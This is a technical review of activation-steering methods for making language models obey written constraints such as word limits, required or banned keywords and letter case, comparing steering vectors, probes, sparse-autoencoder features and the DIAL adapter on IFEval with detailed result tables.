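| Llama 3 3B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

Adding the token to the written instruction removes more than a third of the failures for Llama 3 8B but makes no clear difference for Qwen3-8B. These averages cover length, language and letter-case instructions together, so they don't show how much of the Llama gain comes from length limits.

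The tokens alone do about as well as the written constraints, which no steering vector in the format experiments achieved overall. Radevski and colleagues also compared the tokens with the model's ordinary vocabulary and found that each length token lies closest to the digits of its own limits, such as "50" and "70". This is partly because they initialized each token as the average of the words in its instruction, including the digits. Even so, the token-only scores are hard to explain unless the length tokens carry information about the limit. Each limit requires a separate round of training on 50,000 examples, which a single brevity vector avoids.

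### A vector for each required word

For keywords, Stolfo and colleagues use a separate vector for each rule, which is practical because each vector takes little compute. They run 20 base queries, usually unrelated to the word, with and without a request to include it, and take the difference in mean activations. This requires only 40 passes through the model and no generated text, so a developer could compute the vector when a request arrives. Averaging preserves the information about the word because every prompt with the added request names it.

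Choosing the strength took more work. The formula from the format experiments gave average strengths of about 42 to 52 for Phi-3 and 55 to 74 for Gemma 2 2B, depending on the layer. These were sometimes too weak to change the output, especially with Gemma. The researchers suggest that the signal varies with how well the word fits the query. For example, getting "goal" into an answer about football should be easier than getting it into one about tax law.

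They therefore searched over strengths from 40 to 100 at three layers of Phi-3, and from 60 to 120 at two layers of Gemma. For validation, they used 276 question-word pairs that GPT-4o generated. They rejected any setting that produced even one text with a perplexity below 4, a stricter threshold than the 2.5 they used for format.

GPT-4o chose words likely to appear in an answer to the question. Such words are a good test of bans, because the model has to avoid a word it would naturally use. They are a weaker test of required words, where the hard cases are words that do not fit the topic.

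The test prompts come from IFEval. After prompts that named several keywords were split, there were 86 that require a word and 117 that forbid one. Steering raised the share of Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B answers that contained the required word, both with and without the written request. With only 86 prompts, a gain must be at least 9.3 percentage points to be significant.

Steering reduced quality only slightly. The largest average drop in Phi-3's score was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it occurred when the researchers used the vector without the written request. This is reassuring because they add the vector at every token, including those after the word has appeared.

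### Why the vector for a ban promotes the banned word

For forbidden words, Stolfo and colleagues began with the same method, adding instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and computing the difference in means. When they projected the resulting vectors onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring tokens were often the forbidden word itself. Adding such a vector makes the model more likely to write the word.

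The arithmetic of the projection shows how this happens. The model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying that list with the final activation, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If e is the list for the forbidden word and u is the steering direction, then adding c·u to the activation changes the word's score by

c (u·e)

This leaves out the layers after the edit and a rescaling step before the model computes the scores. When u·e is positive, adding the vector raises the word's score and subtracting it lowers the score.

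Stolfo and colleagues do not explain in detail why u·e comes out positive for a ban, but there is a natural explanation. A prompt that says "do not use the word fish" differs from the plain prompt in two ways: it mentions fish, and it forbids something. A prompt that says "include the word fish" also mentions fish, but it requires something. Suppose the first coordinate of the activation represents fish and the second represents requiring (positive) or forbidding (negative):

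| Edit | Fish | Require or forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Add the exclusion vector | +4 | −1 |
| Add the inclusion vector | +4 | +1 |
| Subtract the inclusion vector | −4 | −1 |
| Subtract the exclusion vector | −4 | +1 |

If the score for "fish" depends mainly on the first coordinate, adding the exclusion vector raises that score almost as much as adding the inclusion vector would. The second coordinate indicates that something is forbidden, but the model's later layers would still have to apply the prohibition to "fish". Subtracting the inclusion vector lowers the first coordinate and moves the second toward "forbidden". Subtracting the exclusion vector would also lower the score for "fish", but it would remove the signal that something is forbidden.

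Stolfo and colleagues chose to subtract the inclusion vector. In validation, this gave higher accuracy than adding the exclusion vector, and a better trade-off between accuracy and degenerate text.

The effect is common but not universal. In Phi-3, the exclusion vector for "books" favored "books" and "book", and the one for "fish" favored "fish" and "marine". But the vector for "adult" favored "youth" and "children", and the one for "hypothesis" favored "instead" and its Italian equivalent. In those two cases the vector seems to point toward a substitute, which is closer to what a ban should do.

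Subtracting the inclusion vector for "fish" could also discourage "marine", which the user never banned, if that vector favors "marine" as the exclusion vector does.

### Combining the written ban with the subtracted vector

Subtracting the inclusion vector reduced the use of forbidden words both with and without a written ban. Stolfo and colleagues give an example of combining the two. The prompt was a question about the steps for documenting a "GM" in the business software SAP, followed by "Do not use the word step." With the written ban alone, Phi-3 wrote a guide that ended with "By following these steps". Subtracting the vector as well changed the ending to "By following this comprehensive guide" and left the rest of the answer usable. The researchers count this as correcting a violation, although "steps" might not violate a literal reading of the ban.

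The example is hard because both the question and the ban contain the word or its plural. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how much a word's natural likelihood affects whether a model obeys a ban on it. The experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as a question about the capital of France, and told the model not to use the expected word. The model used the word anyway in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more.

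Naming a word in order to ban it sometimes made the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model went on to use it, compared with 13% of those where it did not. In most failures, though, the ban lowered the probability by too little. Among prompts where the word was already very likely, the ban cut its probability by 0.90 when it worked and by only 0.19 when it failed. Rana traces the difference to layers 22 to 27, the last six in the model.

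Rana did not test a steering vector, but the results suggest that subtracting one could help, because it lowers the word's score directly whether or not the model's own suppression works. Stolfo and colleagues' search also selected late layers for bans, layer 28 in Phi-3 and layer 22 in Gemma 2 2B. When the forbidden word is the only natural answer, the subtraction would have to be very strong. In Phi-3, stronger subtraction increased compliance whether or not the prompt included the written ban, but the quality of the answers gradually fell.

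A vector could also replace the written ban, which would avoid naming the word at all. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tried this on 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. They steered Gemma 3 4B away from directions associated with the forbidden words and left those words out of the prompt. The results for the different methods were:

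| Method | Descriptions that followed the rules (%) |
|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 |
| Vector only | 55.7 |
| Written ban only | 91.2 |
| Blocking the forbidden tokens | 98.5 |

So the written ban worked far better than the vector, even though the ban named the forbidden words. In a case study in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), most steering methods also struggled with rules about individual tokens, often even at strengths that damaged the model's general abilities.

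The steered descriptions in the Taboo experiment had one apparent advantage. Gemma, acting as the guesser, had the target among its ten most likely answers for 21.1% of them, compared with 11.3% for descriptions written under the ban. But almost half of the steered descriptions broke the rules, which may explain the difference, since a forbidden word is often the best clue.

Candussio and colleagues did not combine the vector with the written ban, so their experiment does not show whether adding the vector would have helped with any of the remaining 8.8%. For a fixed list of forbidden words, a developer should first try their last method, blocking, which sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero at each step. It needs no vector or search for a strength, but it can also rule out harmless words that share a stem with a forbidden one. It has no simple counterpart for required words,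 because a token forced into the text may not fit the sentence.

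## Vectors built from obeyed and ignored instructions, and from sparse features

Most of the steering vectors described so far come from comparing prompts that contain an instruction with prompts that don't, so they capture what changes when the instruction is present. But when steering is combined with written instructions, the cases that need fixing are those where the instruction is present and the model ignores it. A more direct approach is to include the instruction in every prompt and compare the prompts where the model obeyed it with those where it didn't. In principle, this also avoids the problem of exclusion vectors promoting the banned word, because the word appears on both sides of the comparison.

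### Predicting whether the model will obey

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, tried this with five kinds of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word at least a given number of times, leave placeholders such as [name], and end with an exact phrase. In IFEval, each kind of instruction comes with its own tasks, so a difference between obeyed and ignored instructions might only reflect the tasks. To avoid this, they attached all five kinds to the same 100 tasks, such as writing a resume or a joke about programmers. They tested the prompts on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, and checked the answers with IFEval's programs.

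They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last input token, before the model has written anything. The probe computes a score

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that obeyed prompts score high and ignored prompts score low. As in the length experiment by Merzouk and colleagues, the weights can also serve as a steering vector.

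The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen obeyed prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ignored one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They tested it on tasks it had not seen in training, and then on a kind of instruction it had not seen:

| Model | New tasks | New kind of instruction | Ranking by kind alone |
|---|---|---|---|
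| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Heo and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that a model's internal state may indicate, before it answers, whether it will obey, but that no single direction represents obedience to instructions in general.

The last column, which is not in the paper, suggests a simpler explanation for the first column. The models obey some kinds of instruction far more often than others. Phi-3 met all of the word-frequency rules and 94% of the keyword rules, but only 14% of the ending-phrase rules. The researchers appear to have trained one probe on all five kinds together, so it could score well by detecting which kind of instruction the prompt contains. The last column shows the AUROC from ranking prompts only by the published success rate for their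 kind of instruction. This ranking does slightly better than the probe in all four models.

It would also explain why the probe fails on a new kind of instruction. All the prompts in that test are of the same kind, so recognizing the kind no longer helps, and the score falls to about chance. Showing that a model's activations predict its success on individual prompts would require training and testing a probe on a single kind of instruction.

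The researchers repeated the second test with 23 kinds of instruction in eight categories, in case four kinds were too few to learn from. The average AUROC for new categories stayed between 0.44 and 0.57 at the early layers. Scores for single categories varied much more, but some are based on very few successes. For example, the AUROC for Llama 2 13B on language instructions was 0.12, but the model obeyed only 10% of those prompts.

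Under either explanation, a direction learned from some kinds of instruction can't be expected to help with others, so a developer would need examples of obeyed and ignored prompts for each kind. If the model always obeys one kind, as Phi-3 does with word frequency, there are no ignored prompts to learn from, but steering isn't needed for that kind either.

### Steering toward obedience

To test whether the direction affects behavior, Heo and colleagues added it to the activation at the last input token, in the model's last layer. The instruction stayed in the prompt, so this is a comparison of combined with prompt-only. They made the same edit on every prompt, whether or not the model had obeyed it before, and compared the result with adding random directions:

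| Model | No edit (%) | Random direction (%) | Probe direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The probe direction raised the success rate by two to six percentage points, a net gain equal to 5% to 14% of the original failures. Among the answers that followed the instruction, the share that GPT-4 scored above 7 out of 9 for quality stayed the same or rose slightly in every model.

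The researchers also measured rescues and breakages, which few steering papers do. Their "success conversion ratio" is the share of failures that the edit rescued, and their "success preservation ratio" is the share of successes that it did not break. In the invented experiments A and B from the first section, the conversion ratios would be 30% and 70%, and the preservation ratios 97.5% and 87.5%. Both ratios were typically higher for the probe direction than for random directions. Only high-quality answers count, so a bad answer that happens to pass is not counted as a rescue.

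With about 500 prompts per model, the net gains are roughly 10 prompts for Llama 2 7B and 30 for Mistral. Under McNemar's test, Mistral's gain would be significant at the 0.01 level even if the edit had made 40 correct answers wrong, but Llama's would be significant only if the edit had made almost none wrong.

These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers trained the probe on the same prompts they then steered. When they held out 30% of the data, the results were "similar but slightly worse". That drop matters more because the gains are only a few points.

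The location of the edit may also have kept the gains small. The last layer's output at one token affects only the model's choice of the next token. If the researchers edited only the last input token, as they describe, the edit could directly change only the first token of the answer. With greedy decoding, an answer whose first token stayed the same would be identical to the original. A different first token can still affect the rest of the answer, since one that starts with "Sure" may develop differently from one that starts with the resume itself. But steering at every token, as Stolfo and colleagues did, gives many more chances to prevent a violation late in the text, such as a forbidden word in the last paragraph.

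### What the direction might represent

Heo and colleagues also tried to find out what the direction means. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and, for each one, made five versions with a task that should be more familiar to the model, five with a relaxed instruction, and five that rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. They averaged the activations for each set of five and measured how well the shift from the original prompt lined up with the probe direction. In both Llama 2 models, the shift from rephrasing lined up best.

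The researchers suggest that this is why prompt engineering works: rewording a prompt can move its activation from the region of ignored prompts to the region of obeyed ones. The experiment only partly supports this, because it measures the direction of the shift and not whether the model obeyed the reworded prompts more often. Still, rewording seems a useful baseline for steering. If both move the activation in similar ways, a developer should check whether a few rewordings of the instruction would fix the same failures.

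### Picking out features that respond to an instruction

Another way to build the vector is to break the activation into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder and keep only the parts that respond to the instruction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It computes how strongly each direction is present, with most of the values at zero, and then adds up the directions in those amounts. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features correspond to something recognizable, such as French words or references to translation.

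He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used existing autoencoders with 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B and 32,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. They were concerned that a vector built from a single wording would capture that wording and stop working when someone rephrased the instruction. They therefore wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese. The method then has four steps:

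1. Take 800 texts and run the model on each one with and without the instruction.
2. For every feature, count how often it is off without the instruction and on with it. A feature that switches on in 720 of the 800 pairs scores 0.9.
3. Keep the 15 features with the highest scores.
4. During generation, add all 15 directions to the residual stream, each multiplied by its average strength in prompts that contain the instruction.

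In symbols, the edit is

z' = z + Σ αᵢvᵢ

where z is the original activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i and αᵢ is its strength. The score in step 2 ignores features that are on in both versions, even if the instruction makes them much stronger. Difference in means would include such a change.

The researchers tested five instructions: include a keyword, summarize the text, and translate it into French, English or Chinese. Only the keyword instruction is a constraint in Stolfo and colleagues' sense, because translating or summarizing is the whole task. The steered prompts in the paper's examples contain only the text, so these results come from the vector alone. The paper doesn't report combining the vector with a written instruction, so it can't show whether sparse features make a model follow instructions it would otherwise ignore.

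The paper's "strict" and "loose" accuracies also differ from IFEval's. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer five times. An answer counts toward strict accuracy if it fully follows the instruction, and toward loose accuracy if it at least mentions the instruction's keywords. He et al. report strict accuracy above 30% across the tasks and loose accuracy close to that of prompting, though their more detailed figures for French translation on Gemma 2 2B are 23% strict and 64% loose.

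The loose figure is a poor measure of usefulness. One answer that counted as loosely following the keyword instruction was "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information." IFEval's keyword checker would have passed it because it contains "Sunday". Another answer, counted as a loose French translation, was an English passage that asked someone to translate the text into French. In both cases the vector made the model write about the instruction instead of carrying it out.

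Accuracy depended heavily on the number of features. Steering with only the top feature, or with one that responds strongly to words about translation and languages, gave an accuracy of zero. Five features or fewer had almost no effect, 15 worked best, and accuracy fell again as the number approached 30. He and colleagues take this as evidence that an instruction consists of several concepts. However, each added feature also makes the total edit larger, so the edit may simply have been too small with five features and too large with 30. Testing one feature at many strengths, or 15 features at a fixed total size, would distinguish between these explanations.

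The method also depended on steering at the last layer. Loose accuracy on French translation fell from 64% to 33% when the features came from the layer before it, and features from earlier layers produced repetitive and irrelevant text. After the last layer, the model scores the possible next tokens without further processing, so the edit mostly raises the scores of particular words. Several of the chosen features favor French words, and others favor "translation" or "language". That would explain the French output, the answers that only talk about translating, and one failed answer that repeats "Translation" until it ends.

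A related method in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives* (2025) edits features that oppose an instruction as well as those that support it.

### Reading the activation before the behavior starts

Every method requires choosing which text to run the model on and at which token to record the activation. For example, a vector for emoji-heavy answers could come from a prompt that asks for emojis or from an answer full of them. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices while adding the vector in the same way each time. It tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 20 target behaviors, including mentioning a particular thing such as coffee, writing in a style such as angry or emoji-heavy, refusing to answer, and giving nonsensical answers.

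The test questions, such as "What supports creativity?", did not ask for the behavior. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behavior and was still readable, according to a judge model. These are the success rates averaged over the three models:

| Text used to build the vector | Last token (%) | Average over all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6 | 33.3 |
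| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Answer only | 21.6 | 19.8 |

The best vectors came from activations recorded after the model had read the instruction but before it began to answer. The worst came from text that merely contains the behavior. This supports the choice of Stolfo and colleagues, who also recorded activations at the last input token.

The 42.6% in the middle row seems to contradict this pattern, because those texts already show the behavior. Ye and colleagues explain that a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis, so an average over the answer includes some of the same signal. They tested this in two ways.

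The first test used 16 tasks where the behavior ends as soon as it appears, such as giving "small" as the antonym of "big". Vectors recorded just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

In the second test, the researchers took a direction u from activations just before the behavior and removed it from the answer-based vectors v:

v' = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

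For example, if v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The vectors from the middle row of the table then lost between 35% and 41% of their successes. So a good part of their success depended on a signal that is also present before the behavior starts, but more than half did not.

### Subtracting the rest of the prompt

The activation just before an answer also reflects the question, the chat format and any words the answer already begins with. Ye and colleagues remove these influences by what they call tail subtraction. To build a vector for mentioning dogs, they write a prompt with an instruction to talk about dogs, three example answers that do so, and a final question with an unfinished answer that reads "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They run the model on the full prompt, then on the final question and unfinished answer alone, and subtract the second activation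 from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences over 16 such pairs.

The two activations turned out to be very similar in two of the models. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.82 in Qwen and 0.77 in Gemma, compared with 0.55 in Llama. Most of the original activation in Qwen and Gemma therefore had little to do with dogs. Subtracting it improved steering in all three models:

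| Model | No subtraction (%) | Subtracting neutral prompts (%) | Tail subtraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8 | 60.1 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6 | 58.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 34.8 | 54.6 |

The neutral prompts in the middle column have the same layout, but their instructions, examples and unfinished answers do not involve the target. The difference therefore still includes some of the contrast between two unrelated questions. Tail subtraction keeps the question and the opening words identical, so they cancel out more completely.

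Stolfo and colleagues' method already has this property, since each pair contains the same base query with and without the constraint. Tail subtraction is therefore unlikely to improve their vectors by nearly as much as the table shows. The table's results are better evidence that exact pairing is worth the effort, which matters for developers who build a vector from whatever positive and negative examples they have.

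For each method and source, the researchers report the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, measured on the test questions themselves, so absolute success rates would be lower with settings chosen in advance. When they instead chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, vectors recorded after the instruction and question still outperformed those averaged over answers by 20 to 29 percentage points. All of these tests used vectors alone, and none involved a constraint such as JSON or a word limit.

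### Vectors that work on average and fail on single inputs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much smaller differences between ways of building a vector. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and attitudes. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. All seven shifted the model toward the desired answers on average, and none was clearly best. The vectors still pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

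That is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Ye and colleagues report. The difference may be partly because Braun and colleagues always subtracted a closely matched opposite, which removed most of the shared content even from their answer-based vectors. Choosing between two given answers is also easier than writing a whole response in a certain style.

The more important result for combined use is that steering made the model favor the desired answer less on about a third of individual questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior. Braun and colleagues measured the effect on each question by how much steering changed the model's score for the desired answer minus its score for the other answer.

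When steering lowers the gap, the model's answer switches only if the gap becomes negative, so a drop from 4 to 3 still leaves the desired answer ahead. But the finding shows that a vector with a clear positive effect on average can push many individual inputs the wrong way. The same could happen to outputs that already obey a written instruction.

Steering worked most reliably for behaviors whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. The average difference doesn't show how similar those directions are. In the earlier two-query example for the lowercase rule, the differences (2, 5) and (4, 3) average to (3, 4), and both have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with that average. The differences (9, −2) and (−3, 10) also average to (3, 4), but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.41 and 0.59. For the query with the difference (−3, 10), adding (3, 4) raises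 the first number, although the desired behavior would lower it.

A developer can compute these similarities before generating any steered text, using the activations already recorded to build the vector. Low agreement, which Stolfo and colleagues saw for ending phrases, is a sign that the vector may push individual prompts in the wrong direction. High agreement is less conclusive, as their results for the title constraint showed.

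## One adapter for any instruction text, tested with and without the prompt

Most of the vectors described so far serve only one constraint each. *DIAL* replaces them with one small network, an adapter, that takes the text of any instruction as input and computes a new edit for every token. The language model stays unchanged. *DIAL* tests six open models on all of IFEval under all four conditions and counts rescues and breakages.

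### Classifier-free guidance

The adapter learns to imitate classifier-free guidance, a method for weakening or exaggerating a written instruction. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once from the base query alone and once from the base query with the instruction. Guidance combines the two sets of probabilities:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) · π_prompted^α

Here α is the adherence level, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At α = 1 the first factor drops out, which leaves ordinary prompting. Between 0 and 1, the result lies between the model's behavior without the instruction and with it. Above 1, the formula goes past ordinary prompting in the same direction.

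Suppose a user bans commas, and the model is choosing between a comma and the word "and". The comma has a probability of 80% without the ban and 20% with it. Guidance then gives:

| α | Probability of a comma (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (no instruction) | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 (ordinary prompting) | 20 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.5 |

The ban lowers the odds of a comma from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, and each unit of α divides the odds by 16.

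Guidance can therefore only amplify the instruction's existing effect. If the instruction doesn't change a token's probability, no value of α will help, and if it changes the probability in the wrong direction, a high α makes things worse. For example, if a ban raised a forbidden word's probability from 20% to 30%, an effect like the one Rana sometimes saw, guidance at α = 2 would raise it to 42%.

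### Training the adapter

Guidance has to run the model twice for every token. The adapter aims for the same predictions in one run. For Gemma 2 9B it has 20.6 million trainable parameters, about 0.2% as many as the model. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a base query and an instruction, and draw a random α between 0.5 and 2.
2. Give the model only the base query, give the adapter the instruction and α, and let the steered model write an answer.
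3. At each token of that answer, compute the probabilities that guidance at level α would have given.
4. Adjust the adapter so that the steered model's probabilities come closer to them.

The researchers cap α at 2 because guidance itself loses coherence above that. They sample α on a logarithmic scale, so half the values fall below 1. The varied values are necessary because a version trained only at α = 1 behaved the same at every setting.

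Since guidance supplies the target, training needs no example answers and no checker. The training set has 98,625 instructions, including concepts to mention, personas to adopt and constraints on the answer. A program could check fewer than half of the constraints. The drawback is that the adapter learns from the model's own responses, including those that disobey the instruction.

*UniSteer* (2026) also uses one model that takes text as input. It covers personas, concepts, and prompts with several constraints. *DIAL* rates *UniSteer*'s computation per token as high because this kind of method works out each edit in several steps.

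### Whether and how far to move an activation

The adapter works at one layer, near the middle of the model. At each token, it uses the layer's own attention weights to combine information from the instruction's words and from the 16 most recent tokens. From this it computes a direction u of length one and a threshold τ. If the activation's component along u is already at τ or above, the adapter leaves the activation alone. Otherwise it adds just enough of u to reach the threshold:

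h' = h + max(0, τ − u·h)·u

This resembles the formula of Stolfo and colleagues, where the strength also shrinks as the activation approaches a target. But their formula pulls an activation back if it is past the target. This one never does, so it will not weaken an instruction that has already registered strongly. The direction and threshold also change from token to token.

Adding u usually makes the activation longer, and a final step sets how much of the extra length to keep. With u = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and h = (4, −3), the component of h along u is 0, so the adapter adds 5u and gets (7, 1). This increases the length from 5 to 7.1. If the adapter keeps none of the extra length, it shrinks the result to (4.95, 0.71), which has the new direction and the old length. The component along u is then only 3.5, below the threshold of 5. At α = 2, the trained adapters for all six models keep almost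 none of the extra length, so they mainly change the activation's direction.

A higher α increases the number and size of the edits. In persona tests without the written instruction, the adapters edited 12% to 67% of tokens at α = 0.5, depending on the model, and moved each edited activation by 3% to 6% of its length. At α = 2, they edited 77% to 99% of tokens and moved each edited activation by 10% to 14%. If the prompt also included the instruction, more activations might already be past the threshold, so the adapter would make fewer edits.

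### IFEval results under the four conditions

The adapter received the text of the constraint in both the vector-only and the combined condition. These are the prompt-level strict accuracies at α = 1:

| Model | Neither (%) | Prompt-only (%) | Vector-only (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | 72.8 | 44.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 72.3 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 73.6 | 41.6 | 75.6 |
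| Phi-4 14B | 10.0 | 61.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.8 | 83.4 | 53.0 | 85.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.5 | 53.4 | 29.6 | 65.1 |

The adapter alone achieves roughly half of what prompting with the written constraint does. Raising α to 2 brings the adapter to between 41% and 57%, still far below prompting. Combining the two beats prompting alone in every model except Qwen, and the two models that did worst with prompting alone gain the most from adding the adapter.

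The next table gives the rescues and breakages behind the combined scores. Dividing them by the number of prompts that failed or passed under prompt-only gives the last two columns:

| Model | Rescues | Breakages | Failures rescued (%) | Successes broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 46 | 24 | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45 | 47 | 30 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 47 | 41 | 12 |
| Phi-4 14B | 62 | 35 | 30 | 10 |
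| LFM2.5 1.2B | 29 | 17 | 32 | 4 |
| Ministral 8B | 84 | 21 | 33 | 7 |

In five of the six models, the adapter fixes close to a third of the failures. The net gains differ because some models had more failures to fix and because the adapter breaks passing prompts two to three times as often in some models as in others. Qwen's accuracy barely changes, but 92 of its 541 prompts switch between pass and fail.

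Some of these changes are probably noise. Guidance at α = 1 is mathematically the same as prompting, but their scores differ by up to 2.4 points, which the researchers attribute to differences between the two inference programs. The gains for Llama and LFM2.5 are smaller than 2.4 points. McNemar's exact test gives p ≈ 0.012 for Gemma, 0.008 for Phi-4 and far below 0.001 for Ministral. So there is strong evidence of reinforcement in Ministral, reasonable evidence in Phi-4 and Gemma, and little in the other three.

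The best α also varies by model. Llama scores highest at α = 0.5, with 78.0%, and falls to 71.2% at α = 2, which is worse than prompting alone. Ministral improves up to α = 1.5, where it reaches 67.5%.

The researchers tested whether a more forceful prompt could match the adapter on personas and concepts. They added a sentence asking the model to follow the instruction at a stated level, up to "as strongly as possible", but this made little difference. Qwen's persona score was 76.9 out of 100 with the ordinary prompt, 80.0 with the strongest wording and 89.8 with the adapter at α = 2. However, the adapter also lowered Qwen's coherence score from 89.2 to 74.7.

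### Comparison with guidance itself

In logarithms, guidance adds α times the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions to the unprompted ones. Suppose the adapter's edit has exactly this effect and the model has already read the instruction. The result is then

log π_prompted + α (log π_prompted − log π_base)

which is guidance at level 1 + α. The combined condition at α = 1 should therefore match guidance at α = 2. The table below compares these, along with the best score that each method reached at any of the four levels tested:

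| Model | Combined, α = 1 (%) | Guidance, α = 2 (%) | Best combined (%) | Best guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.9 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 66.7 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 85.6 | 81.1 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 65.1 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.1 |

The prediction holds to within a point for Gemma, Qwen and Llama. It is clearly off for Phi-4, where the adapter does worse than guidance, and for LFM2.5, where the adapter does better.

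For Qwen, guidance doesn't beat ordinary prompting at any level, so the adapter's lack of a net gain probably comes from the method it imitates rather than from poor imitation.

The adapter's main advantage over guidance is speed on a busy server. With 256 simultaneous requests, Gemma 2 9B produces 12,863 tokens per second without steering, 12,479 with the adapter and 5,239 with guidance. Guidance is the simpler choice for a developer with little traffic, because it needs no training and is only about 14% slower than the unsteered model on a single request. Training an adapter on the full instruction set took between 30 and 150 GPU-hours, depending on the model.

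### Which constraints gain and which lose

*DIAL* divides IFEval's 834 individual constraints into ten categories. Six of these apply to the whole response, such as its length or language. The other four are local, meaning that they concern particular words or places in the text. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changes when the adapter at α = 1 joins the written constraint:

| Category (number of constraints) | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Phi-4 | LFM2.5 | Ministral |
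|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole response** | | | | | | |
| Letter case (89) | +16 | +9 | +3 | +17 | +2 | +21 |
| Length (131) | +7 | +6 | +6 | +10 | +8 | +11 |
| Format (157) | 0 | +4 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +17 |
| Punctuation (66) | +6 | +3 | +5 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Language (31) | +3 | −29 | 0 | −3 | −6 | +10 |
| Wrapping, e.g. in quotation marks (65) | +2 | −17 | −18 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| **Local** | | | | | | |
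| Keywords (163) | +2 | +2 | +6 | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Markers, e.g. a postscript (53) | +11 | −2 | +6 | +2 | 0 | +9 |
| Copying text (41) | −2 | +5 | 0 | +15 | −2 | +20 |
| Exact word positions (38) | −18 | −8 | −3 | −8 | +3 | +3 |

Adding the adapter to the prompt helps all six models follow letter-case, length and keyword rules. Phi-4, for example, follows 52.8% of letter-case rules with the prompt alone and 69.7% with the adapter added. The adapter used alone does best on letter case, as Stolfo and colleagues' vectors did. Gemma follows 85.4% of these rules with only the adapter at α = 2, compared with 71.9% with only the prompt.

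In one example of a rescue, the prompt asked Gemma for a journal entry about stress management in fewer than six sentences. With the prompt alone, Gemma wrote too many sentences. With the adapter added, it stayed within the limit at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. The researchers chose this example because the adapter did well on it.

The losses are concentrated in a few kinds of instruction. Qwen answered in the right language all 31 times with the prompt alone and 22 times with the adapter added. Its accuracy on wrapping fell from 90.8% to 73.8%, and Llama's from 92.3% to 73.8%. Gemma's accuracy on exact word positions fell from 89.5% to 71.1%.

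Most of these losses involve rules that depend on one or two places in the text. Wrapping a response in quotation marks, for example, requires a mark at the start and another at the end, although the category counts as whole-response. Letter-case rules, which gain the most, don't depend on particular places. Ministral is an exception, improving on both wrapping and word positions.

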